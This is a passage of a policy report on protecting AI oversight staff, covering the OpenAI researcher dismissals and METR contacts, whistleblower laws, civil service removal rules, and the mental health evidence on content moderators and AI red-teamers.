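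Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. The three deny wrongdoing. The same article says that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had reasons to worry about leaks that were unrelated to safety research. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, were set to delete messages after a set time. Many people use this setting for ordinary privacy, but it may leave no way for OpenAI to prove a leak or for the researchers to disprove one.

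OpenAI's public statements did not specify which policies the three had broken, what information was involved or who received it. METR declined to comment. Applying the test suggested earlier, whether the employer would have treated a more agreeable colleague the same way, requires these facts. The three may have broken a real rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because of whom they were talking to. It is also possible that only one side is right.

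Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) appeared on the day the news broke, a week before the three researchers gave their account. The word "whistleblower" may not fit that account, because a whistleblower discloses wrongdoing and the researchers say they did their assigned work and disclosed nothing confidential.

On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. In 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November, they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. These are the right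 questions, but OpenAI doesn't have to answer a letter from individual members of Congress, as it would a committee subpoena.

### Effects on the remaining staff

Korbak and colleagues say that the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. Nobody has surveyed those coworkers, so the size of the effect is unknown. But the dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI did nothing wrong. An employee who has to talk to METR next month knows that the last contact person lost his job, but not what he did, so she will probably say less than the rules allow.

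The episode also resembles one in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. He also said the company had told him that he was dismissed rather than warned because of a memo he had written about its security. That is his account, and two disputes in two and a half years do not prove a pattern. They do suggest that safety staff and their employer can easily disagree about the rules for sharing documents with outside researchers.

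The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that METR and three other organisations would assess its safety work from inside the company. One of them, Transluce, has a six-week pilot in which its staff work at OpenAI's offices and review the company's own tests for behaviours such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). However, the access appears much more restricted than the employee-like access Altman promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but reaches the same conclusion about the access. No public evidence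 shows whether the dismissals were connected to the restrictions.

### What whistleblower laws cover

In most of the US, a private employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid dismissing an employee for making a protected disclosure. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on who made it, what it was about and who received it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law with whistleblower protections written for people who work on the most capable AI models. The EU's general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A group of US senators introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

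| Law | People it protects | Disclosures that count | Permitted recipients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's own safety rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with similar duties who can investigate or fix the problem | A court order against the retaliation, and legal fees for an employee who wins |
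| EU directive | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, among others | A breach of the AI Act | The employer's reporting channel, a public authority, or in limited cases the public | Temporary court protection, and compensation under national law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a superior | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

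SB 53 helps employees most by shifting part of the burden of proof to the employer. The employee has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal. The employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The EU directive goes further, because the court presumes retaliation once she shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The employer then has to justify what it did.

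SB 53 is narrow, though. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who comes across a danger while working on something else is not a covered employee, and neither is a contractor. California's general whistleblower law may give them some protection, but it covers reports of illegal conduct, and building a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal.

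The EU directive protects far more people, including those who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, but only if they report a breach of EU law. An American researcher would also struggle to enforce it against an American employer. The AI Office's online tool, which accepts anonymous reports, may be more useful to her.

### A researcher who shares test results

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco finds that a new model gives useful help with a biological weapon in 12 of 100 attempts, compared with 2 for the previous model. She emails the results to an outside evaluator that her employer has hired, and the employer dismisses her for it.

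Under SB 53 she is a covered employee, and the danger is probably serious enough, but the email is not protected because an outside evaluator is not a permitted recipient. The federal bill would not protect it either, since its list of recipients also leaves out private evaluators. Under the EU directive, the evaluator would count as a recipient only if the employer had chosen it to run the company's internal reporting channel. Public disclosure is lawful in an emergency or after the authorities fail to act, but a private email to one organisation is not public disclosure.

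All three therefore leave out one of the most important kinds of contact in AI oversight. Lawmakers probably had a good reason to keep the lists short, since an employee who could lawfully send secrets to anyone calling itself an evaluator could send them to a competitor. A narrower fix would add to the lists only evaluators that a public body has approved, such as the organisations California can now designate.

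The result changes if the researcher first writes to her manager that the model looks dangerous. That message is a protected disclosure under SB 53, so if the employer dismisses her a week later, she can argue that the message contributed. But the employer will cite her email to the evaluator as its legitimate reason, and if she broke a clear written rule, the employer may win. She is safest if she reports inside the company in writing, gets written permission to contact the evaluator, and sees a lawyer before doing anything without permission. US trade secret law lets her show confidential material to a lawyer or a government official, in confidence, solely to report a suspected breach of the law.

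Nobody yet knows how well SB 53 works. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly anonymised figures on employees' reports, which will at least show whether anyone uses the law.

### Agency heads and civil servants

Public overseers have different protections, and in the US these have weakened. For-cause protection lets a president dismiss an official only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. Congress gave it to the leaders of many regulatory commissions, and in 1935 the Supreme Court upheld it for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC enforces consumer protection law against many companies, including AI companies.

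In March 2025 President Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because keeping her in office would not fit his administration's priorities. He did not allege misconduct. A federal judge ordered her reinstatement, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. At the hearing that December, most of the justices seemed ready to side with the president but make an exception for the Federal Reserve. An AI regulator would find it hard to claim the Fed's history and function. Anyone designing a federal AI agency should plan for a president who can dismiss its leaders over policy.

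Separate rules protect the staff below them. A US agency that wants to dismiss an established career official for misconduct normally has to give 30 days' written notice with reasons, let the official reply, and then issue a written decision. The official can then appeal to an outside board. These rights usually begin only after one or two years of probation, so almost everyone in a newly founded AI office would lack them.

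In February 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management issued a rule creating a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career posts that influence policy. The office expects about 50,000 posts to qualify, roughly 2% of the federal workforce. Once the president moves a post into the category, its holder loses the usual notice and appeal rights. The rule forbids dismissal over party loyalty and requires agencies to protect whistleblowers, but it leaves agencies to enforce both protections themselves. An official who drafts AI testing standards could plausibly count as influencing policy. One who only runs the tests has a better argument for being left out, but the president decides.

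The UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office don't have commissioners who can be removed only for cause either. Each is part of a larger government body, so its staff depend on ordinary employment and civil service rules, and its leaders depend on the support of ministers or European Commissioners.

### Arguments about easy removal

Supporters of easy removal argue that voters elect a president or a government to carry out a programme, and can punish them at the next election if the programme fails. If an unelected official can block it and nobody can dismiss her, they say, voters have no one to hold responsible. The administration also argues that the old procedures make it too slow and difficult to remove people who perform badly. There is some evidence that removal can be useful. The study of US utility commissioners mentioned earlier found that ousting them appeared to lower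 electricity prices.

The counterargument is that experts who can lose their jobs over a finding will start to adjust their findings. The best regulatory evidence for this also comes from utility commissions, where Leaver found that commissioners with longer terms opened more reviews when companies' costs were falling. The two findings are compatible because job security can protect both good and bad commissioners.

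The model of threats described earlier shows why pressure from an employer deserves special attention: an employer can dismiss someone at little cost, while an outsider has to pay for investigators or lawyers. In the worked example, which uses invented cost curves, the smallest prize that justified an attempt to influence the official was 25. If punishing the official costs a tenth as much, that threshold falls to about 4.5, so a threat becomes worthwhile even for a minor favour. A procedure that then made dismissal five times as expensive would raise the threshold to 16.7.

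The argument from elections seems strong for people who decide policy but weak for people who report facts. Voters may well want a government that accepts more risk from AI in return for faster growth, and that government should be able to appoint an agency head who agrees. But voters gain nothing if it can also dismiss an evaluator for reporting that a model failed 12 of 100 tests. An agency can separate the two jobs by letting its head, who answers to elected leaders, decide how to respond to results, while evaluators determine the results and publish them under a procedure the head cannot change. This separation can't always be complete, because choosing which tests to run is partly a policy decision.

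### Written rules for contact with evaluators

A developer can remove much of the uncertainty by putting in writing, before an evaluator arrives, which staff may talk to the evaluator, what information they may share without asking, and what information needs approval. The document would also name someone who answers questions about unclear cases within a day. If a researcher follows an answer in good faith, the company cannot later punish her for it.

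Contact should take place on the company's own systems, with no disappearing messages. This protects the company's secrets and gives the researcher a record of what she said. Employees may reasonably fear that their managers will read everything, so they need a separate, confidential way to report concerns about those managers.

The main evidence for such a rule is a single case, the OpenAI dispute. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but the researchers say the company was still writing them. A dated document would at least settle that point. OpenAI's protocols for its November pilot now cover employees' discussions with assessors, how to resolve disputes and what assessors may publish. The protocols were also a chance to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which Korbak and colleagues had asked for in October.

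Written permission can also make oversight worse. If the list of permitted topics is short and approval takes two weeks, the company controls what the evaluator learns while appearing to cooperate. A better rule lists what staff may not share, such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and customers' data, and lets them share everything else. The evaluator should also be able to report publicly how many requests the company refused.

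### Review and reasons before a dismissal

A company could agree not to dismiss safety staff until an independent person has reviewed the evidence. The reviewer might be a retired judge or an employment lawyer whom the company appoints for a fixed term and cannot dismiss early. The reviewer would ask whether the employee broke a rule that the employee could have known about, and whether the company had treated similar breaches the same way.

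A company that suspects someone of leaking model designs can protect its security by suspending her access immediately, while still paying her during the review. For a researcher who earns $300,000 a year, ten working days of paid leave cost about $11,500, which is very little for a large developer. The reviewer can see confidential evidence without publishing it.

Board committees are a weaker substitute, because their members often rely on the same executives for information. They still could have been useful at OpenAI, but the three researchers wrote to its safety committees only after the company had fired them, when the committees could at most have reversed a public decision.

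No AI company has published results from a procedure like this, so the evidence comes from elsewhere. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Among employees who had exposed a fraud and whose names were known, 82% said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. That figure doesn't measure the risk for all employees who report something, because the sample leaves out people whose managers quietly fixed the problem. But it does show that laws that compensate people afterwards left many of them without a job in the meantime. A review before dismissal avoids that if the reviewer is willing to block the dismissal.

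Written reasons are an even smaller burden on the employer, who gives the employee a short statement of which rule she broke, when and how, and lets her publish it with any trade secrets removed. This puts the employer's account on record. US courts can treat changes in an employer's explanation as a sign that the stated reason is false, but a change is harder to prove when the employee has nothing in writing.

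Employers have legitimate reasons to say little publicly about a dismissal. Details can breach the former employee's privacy, damage her chances of another job or expose the company to a defamation claim. None of these reasons prevents the company from giving her the details privately. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details, even in private.

### Non-disparagement terms

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Under the exit papers, those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign, and later said that the shares had made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI apologised, dropped them and released former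 employees from them. It said it had never taken anyone's shares away.

The following month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles, according to VentureBeat. In short, companies would:

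- drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- let staff discuss risks openly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from retaliating against people who go public after other routes have failed.

The last principle is the most contentious, because the employee herself would judge whether the other routes had failed. An honest company would give up almost nothing by accepting the first, because a confidentiality agreement already protects its secrets and a ban on criticism only adds protection from embarrassment.

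The law leaves employers to decide much of what former employees may say about safety. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects, and the EU directive does not let workers sign away their rights under it. Neither frees a former employee to tell a journalist or an outside evaluator, in general terms, that she thinks the company is careless. A fair contract would say that nothing in it prevents truthful statements about safety, and that employees keep the pay they have earned whether or not they stay silent.

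There is good evidence that such terms can put heavy pressure on people, since the value of the shares shows directly how much money they would lose by speaking. It is much harder to know how many people the terms silenced, because those who signed could not say so.

These terms also affect the next employers of former company staff. Suppose 6 of the 24 evaluators in the example office used to work for the same developer and signed such a promise. A quarter of the team could then face a claim for contributing to a critical report on that developer. The office should ask about these agreements before it hires anyone, and ask the developer for a written release.

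## Limiting the psychological harm of reviewing disturbing material

Oversight work can harm people even when nobody threatens them or wants them to leave, because someone has to look at the worst material that people upload or AI models produce. Psychologists have surveyed content moderators about the effects for several years, but they know much less about the people who test AI models.

### What reviewers and testers see and do

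Content moderators review queues of posts that users or software have flagged, often with only 10 to 30 seconds for each decision, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). Many of these posts are harmless, but of the 166 moderators in the international survey in *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 90% had to review pornographic or explicit material, 68% terrorism and 66% the physical or sexual abuse of children.

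Many data labellers never see anything upsetting, but some see much the same material as moderators do. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how moderators in Kenya labelled written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence that OpenAI sent their employer for safety work on ChatGPT.

Red-teamers try to make an AI model produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the problem before release. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), the tester takes on the role of an adversary such as a terrorist or sex trafficker, invents a plan that person might use, and then judges how harmful the model's answer is. She may first have to study how a hateful group talks.

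Unlike content moderators, red-teamers help to create the disturbing material they see. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, worry that this can cause moral injury, meaning guilt and shame over doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Knowing that a chatbot isn't a person may not prevent this distress. They cite an experiment in which participants showed physical signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a virtual character they knew to be unreal. Participants who communicated with the character only by text also showed signs of stress, though to a lesser degree.

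Interviews and press accounts describe nightmares, guilt and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers, but the testers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. This evidence doesn't show how common the harm is.

### Post-traumatic stress, secondary traumatic stress and burnout

A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, followed by symptoms such as unwanted memories, avoidance of reminders, persistent fear or guilt, and constant watchfulness. Repeatedly seeing graphic details on a screen can count as exposure only if it is part of the person's job, as it is for moderators.

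Secondary traumatic stress has symptoms similar to those of post-traumatic stress disorder, but it comes from exposure to other people's suffering. Psychologists first studied it in jobs such as social work. Some people also come to see themselves and the world differently, which psychologists call vicarious trauma. *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 11 moderators who had reviewed child sexual abuse material. The moderators described intrusive thoughts about the material in situations that resembled what they had seen, and some avoided children.

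Burnout means emotional exhaustion, cynicism and a feeling of achieving little. It can develop in any job with too much work, even if none of the material is disturbing.

Researchers usually measure these conditions with questionnaires:

- The PDS-5 asks how severe 20 symptoms of PTSD are and gives a score from 0 to 80. Someone who scores 27.5 or more has "probable" PTSD.
- The Core-10 asks ten questions about general psychological distress in the past week and gives a score from 0 to 40. Scores of 11 or more suggest a clinical problem.
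- The ProQOL scores burnout and secondary traumatic stress separately, each from 10 to 50. Scores up to 22 are low.

A diagnosis requires an interview, in which a trained clinician can ask what a symptom is like and whether it relates to a traumatic event.

In *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, Gonzalez and Matias (2024) reviewed 143 studies that validated mental health measures in related occupations and identified 12 measures that researchers could adapt to content review. They found serious gaps in the regions where much of the work takes place. A cut-off that works for patients in one country may misclassify moderators in another. They also distinguish tools for diagnosing a person from tools for studying a workplace. An oversight body needs a workplace tool to find out whether its tests are harming staff, while an evaluator who claims compensation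 needs a diagnosis.

### How common the symptoms are

Gauthier and colleagues gave only questionnaires to their international sample, recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. In the Seattle area, they also interviewed 45 people and assessed them again three months later. Only 19 of the 45 were moderators. The other 26 were data labellers or technology support workers who did not expect to see distressing material.

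| Result at the first assessment | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison workers (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 26% | 26% | 15% |
| Current PTSD, interview | No interviews | 5% | 0% |
| Probable depression, questionnaire | 48% | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, interview | No interviews | 16% | 0% |
| Past major depression, interview | No interviews | 58% | 27% |
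| Hazardous drinking, questionnaire | 18% | 11% | 38% |

The true rate of PTSD in the international sample may be well below the reported 26%. Five of the US moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off, but the interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one. The international moderators still clearly reported many symptoms.

The interviewers also rated PTSD symptoms as more severe among moderators than in the comparison group. But they rated symptoms only in people who had experienced a qualifying traumatic event, and apparently only one comparison worker had. Much of this difference therefore came from the method.

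The evidence on depression is somewhat better. Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but only three moderators and no comparison workers had one. If three cases fell at random among the 45 people, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time. The difference in past depression is based on more cases, 11 moderators and 7 comparison workers, but nobody assessed these people before they took the job. The difference may therefore exist because people with a history of depression were more likely to become moderators or to stay.

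### Why studies disagree about exposure

*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence et al., 2024) reports an anonymous online survey of 167 moderators. Those who saw distressing material every day reported more distress and secondary trauma than those who saw it less than monthly. Spence and DeMarco found the same pattern at a single company, where 160 of about 200 moderators responded. Because so many responded, the pattern there is unlikely to be due to distressed moderators being more willing to take part.

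Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and how many hours a day people spent on distressing material. Frequent negative thoughts (such as "I'm a loser"), general life stress, and coping by avoidance (for example, by drinking or giving up) were stronger predictors. Distress about intrusive memories also predicted symptoms in the international sample, and a poor workplace culture was associated with more depression. Negative thoughts at the first assessment predicted PTSD and depression symptoms three months later. This finding is partly circular, because such thoughts are a feature of depression.

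The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different amounts of exposure. Most moderators in the Gauthier study spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material, probably because employers had set limits. A study that compares two hours a day with four can easily miss an effect that appears when people with daily exposure are compared with people who have almost none.

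In the international sample, each extra hour a day of disturbing material was associated with 0.64 more points on the PTSD questionnaire (95% confidence interval −0.64 to 1.91). If the true effect were 1.91 points for every hour, eight hours a day would add about 15 points, more than half the score needed for probable PTSD. The study therefore doesn't show that a full day of such material is safe.

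The choice of statistical model can also hide an effect of exposure. Gauthier and colleagues included hours of exposure and distress about intrusive memories in the same model. If disturbing material harms people by causing such memories, the estimated effect of hours in that model will be small. In the survey by Spence and colleagues, exposure also stopped being a significant predictor once they accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. Good working conditions may protect people, or the people with the most exposure may have the worst conditions.

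The direction of causation is also uncertain. Spence and colleagues asked moderators how often they saw something that an average person might find upsetting, and someone who is already unwell may count more posts as upsetting. On balance, daily exposure probably harms some people. Among those who already face it for a few hours a day, working conditions may matter more than an extra hour of exposure.

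### Pay, permits and secrecy

African moderators seem to have much worse mental health than those in the earlier surveys. Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former content moderators in Africa, most of whom worked for Meta or TikTok, and interviewed 15 of them. Their average Core-10 score was 21.9, compared with 10.7 at the company that Spence and DeMarco studied.

More frequent exposure was again associated with more distress, about 0.9 points for each step on a seven-step frequency scale. Moving from the lowest step to the highest would add 5.4 points, about half the gap between the two groups, so something else must explain the rest.

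The interviewees described low pay, contracts that ended suddenly and employers who let their work permits expire, which left some afraid of the police and unable to visit home. Secrecy agreements stopped them from talking about what they had seen. This fits Gauthier and colleagues' finding, from an international sample, that moderators who had discussed their job with fewer people had more symptoms of PTSD and depression.

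The survey did not measure pay, permits or secrecy, so the evidence for these causes depends on moderators' own accounts. Abdelkadir and colleagues also recruited through moderators' online groups, which may attract people with grievances, and 62% of respondents had already left the job. The comparison with other regions probably overstates the gap, but the interviewees' complaints are specific and an employer could fix most of them.

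Former TikTok moderators were more distressed than current ones, with an average score of 21.1 compared with 17.2. The harm may last after moderators leave the job, or the most distressed moderators may be the ones who leave. Former moderators who had found other work were doing better than those who had not.

### Whether harm to the reviewer becomes harm to the review

Repeated exposure to a false claim can make it seem more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines. The moderators rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. They then judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones.

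Participants rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. Lin and colleagues describe this as a 7.1% relative increase, which means about 32 more "true" ratings per 1,000 headlines. The effect was similar for true and false headlines.

In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some rated the headlines for accuracy rather than interest when they first saw them. This eliminated the effect for false headlines. A general warning that some statements may be false seems to be no substitute, since *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found that such warnings made no significant difference.

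Lin and colleagues ran the experiments with TaskUs, which sells moderation services and employed several of them. However, they published their plans in advance and randomly chose who was asked the accuracy question, so the results are good evidence that the effect exists and that the question helps. The experiments measured the effect of one repetition within one sitting. Nobody knows whether months of exposure have a larger effect, although journalists have reported that some moderators came to believe conspiracy theories they were assigned to review.

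An AI evaluator may read the same false claim in hundreds of a model's answers. Her form could have a question about whether the claim is true before the one about how harmful it is. Answering the first question would take a few seconds each time.

The evidence on desensitisation is weaker. Several people told Abdelkadir and colleagues that extreme behaviour had come to seem normal, and one said he saw people crash on the road and found it "just funny". A desensitised reviewer might underrate serious material, but the study did not measure mistakes.

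An experiment with softened text suggests that a change in feeling doesn't always change the decision. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 80 people to review hateful comments as moderators. Those who saw toned-down versions rated the comments as less severe, but the accuracy of moderation decisions was between 75% and 80% in every group. An AI evaluator often has to rate severity, so desensitisation could affect her results more directly. An office could check for this by mixing a few outputs from the previous year into her work and comparing her new ratings with the old ones.

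### Blurring, softened text and pleasant pictures

Image filters have the best experimental support. Park and colleagues summarise experiments in which greyscale and blurring improved reviewers' mood without making their decisions worse. Letting reviewers uncover parts of a blurred image as needed reduced distress further. In tests with video, a filter that made footage look like a cartoon seemed to reduce negative emotions. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) also count *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) among the positive results. These studies show people's immediate reactions but not whether fewer of them become ill after a year.

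Moderators in Africa were less impressed with a tool that greys out part of an image. One told Abdelkadir and colleagues that it makes people miss violations and lose accuracy. A filter that reviewers can switch off avoids this problem, but they then have to see the unfiltered image in difficult cases.

Softening text appears to help less. The system that Park and colleagues built hides which group a comment attacks and uses a language model to rewrite insults, and reviewers can click to see the original. It did not improve participants' mood or reduce their fatigue, though it slightly increased the share of hateful comments they caught. Many participants still described it as a helpful buffer, so an office that judged such a tool only by whether staff liked it could easily overestimate its benefits.

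Cook and Cai (2022), in *Awe Versus Aww*, showed pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes to moderators during breaks. More than 300 experienced moderators took part, and the pictures had little effect. The longer people had done the job, the worse they felt.

### Limits on hours and rotation

The case for limiting hours comes from surveys, not trials. Gauthier and colleagues recommend daily and weekly limits, as well as periods of weeks or months on other work. Spence and DeMarco found that daily exposure is associated with more distress than weekly or monthly exposure, which also favours giving people days without disturbing material. But no survey has established a safe number of hours. Moderators in the international sample averaged three hours a day and still reported many symptoms.

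Rotation reduces each evaluator's exposure to disturbing material but exposes more evaluators to it. Suppose the example office has 60 hours of disturbing tests a week. Four evaluators could each do 15 hours, or three a day, and the other 20 would see none of it. If 12 evaluators shared the work, each would do five hours a week, but three times as many people would be exposed.

If harm rises in proportion to hours, rotating the work among more people doesn't change the total harm. If the third hour of the day does more damage than the first, rotation reduces the total. But if most of the harm comes from a few images that people cannot forget, rotation could increase it, because more people would see such an image. The existing surveys are too crude to show which of these is true. Until there is better evidence, the office could share the work among volunteers, give each of them several days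 a week without it, and let anyone stop without giving a reason.

### Counselling independent of the employer

All 15 people interviewed by Abdelkadir and colleagues complained that counselling at work was not confidential. Some said managers had learned what moderators told their counsellors. Others described counsellors with no training in trauma, including one who asked a moderator to imagine a horrifying scene again.

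At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who worried about confidentiality had more distress, more secondary trauma and lower wellbeing. Those who used the wellbeing service had less secondary trauma, but not less distress. These are only associations, and people in poor health may worry more about who will find out. Neither study compared in-house counsellors with independent ones.

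Keeping counselling independent of the employer is still a sensible precaution, because people who are afraid to speak get little from it. An office can pay an outside therapist for a number of sessions without learning who attended. It should cover contractors too, and keep paying for a period after people leave. Its confidentiality agreements should explicitly allow staff to talk to the therapist. An evaluator can explain how a test affected her without repeating the weapon instructions the model gave.

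### Resilience training at TaskUs

Savio and colleagues followed 311 moderators at TaskUs who were offered training in skills such as calming the body and managing thoughts. The company paid for the time, and attendance was 80–90%. The researchers all worked for TaskUs.

Average secondary traumatic stress did not change significantly over the study, which the company describes as 18 months long. Burnout rose by 1.2 points on its 40-point range between the first and last surveys, and resilience and satisfaction from helping people fell slightly. The study had no control group, so the results can't show whether untrained moderators would have done worse or just as well.

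Only 131 of the 311 took the last survey. The others may have left the company, declined to answer or not worked there long enough, and the researchers could not tell which. The published averages show that these 180 people were already doing slightly worse at the second survey, scoring 22.3 for secondary traumatic stress compared with 20.4 for those who remained in the study. If the people who struggled most were more likely to be missing from the last survey, the average could stay flat even as some moderators became ill.

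TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological resilience, so its moderators may cope better than most with or without training. *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener* reports that scores on the company's hiring test predicted later burnout and secondary traumatic stress. Screening may reduce harm, but only by changing who does the work.

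Savio and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw definitive causal conclusions. The TaskUs announcement makes a much stronger claim, describing the stable scores as "proving that evidence-based intervention programs effectively mitigate the work's impact".

The researchers argue that withholding the training from some moderators would have been unethical. An employer could instead start training a randomly chosen half of its new staff in January and the other half in April, and compare the two groups in March. Everyone would receive the training, and the second group would serve as a control for the first three months.

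### Remedies for people who test AI models

Filters work well for evaluators who test image and video generators. An evaluator can often tell from a blurred picture whether the model complied with a forbidden request, and she can unblur it only when she is unsure. Most red-teaming uses text, however, and hiding hateful words in the model's answer does little to protect a tester who has just written the same words in the prompt.

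Reducing how much she has to read would probably help more. Moderators in Africa wanted software to handle the most extreme material and to warn them about what was coming. An AI model could sort a test's outputs and pass the uncertain ones to the evaluator, along with a sample of the rest to check the sorting. Warnings are easier to give in AI testing than in moderation because the office chooses the subject of a test in advance. An evaluator who has just had a child could swap with a colleague before a week of tests on child abuse.

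Evaluators also need a way to leave the role they have been playing. Pendse and colleagues suggest learning from actors, who also must portray cruel people, and from therapists and conflict photographers. No trial has tested this on red-teamers, but an office could try it cheaply, for example by having the evaluator and a colleague end each session by discussing the role and why the test required it.

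Some testers are asked to draw on their own background. A woman from a religious minority may recognise coded abuse that her colleagues miss, which makes her valuable for the tests that could hurt her most. She should be able to refuse those tests without losing other work.

In the survey by Spence and colleagues, moderators who received feedback about how their work helped users had less distress and secondary trauma, as did those who could talk to colleagues about the work. Evaluators often hand over a report and never learn what happened next. At little cost, a developer could tell them which of their findings led to a change in the model, and the office could ask for this in its testing agreement.

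An oversight body could also give new evaluators a short questionnaire before their first disturbing test and every six months afterward, to collect the evidence that most of these studies lack. An outside clinician should hold the answers. If only six people in an office do this work, even an average could reveal that one of them is ill, so several offices should pool their results before publishing them.

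## Setting a review workload that people can sustain

Too much material can wear reviewers down even if none of it is upsetting. AI makes this more likely because a model can write a report or a computer program in minutes that a person may need hours to check. When output grows faster than the number of reviewers, each item gets less attention, and some reviewers approve work they have hardly read.

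### How checking gets worse

In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026), Tate and Yang, two researchers in New Zealand, draw on a panel discussion and conversations with organisations that use AI. They report that the person who drafted a document used to do about 80% of the work and an expert reviewer did the rest, but that these shares have now reversed. Someone who knows little about a subject can use AI to generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and the expert then spends hours correcting it. If each report takes half an hour to generate and four hours to correct, one drafter can keep eight experts busy.

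Some reviewers cope by letting doubtful work through. Others burn out and resign, and the junior colleagues who replace them trust AI more and approve its work faster. Tate and Yang explain how review can decline, but they give no figures on how often it does.

Programmers report similar problems. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) quotes one who found a few hours of reading AI-written code more draining than spending twice as long writing code. Others said that reviewers are less careful when code looks polished, and that they have to work out what the code was supposed to do before they can check it. People who are happy with their workload have less reason to comment on it, so these opinions probably exaggerate the problem. Of the code reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% considered low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, but only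 25.9% considered them a major one.

Overloaded reviewers may also hand the checking to AI. Academics interviewed for *Beyond Detection* (2026) said having too many papers to review tempts people to do this. Senior reviewers then have to check whether AI wrote the reviews, which adds to their load. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote the full text of 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference.

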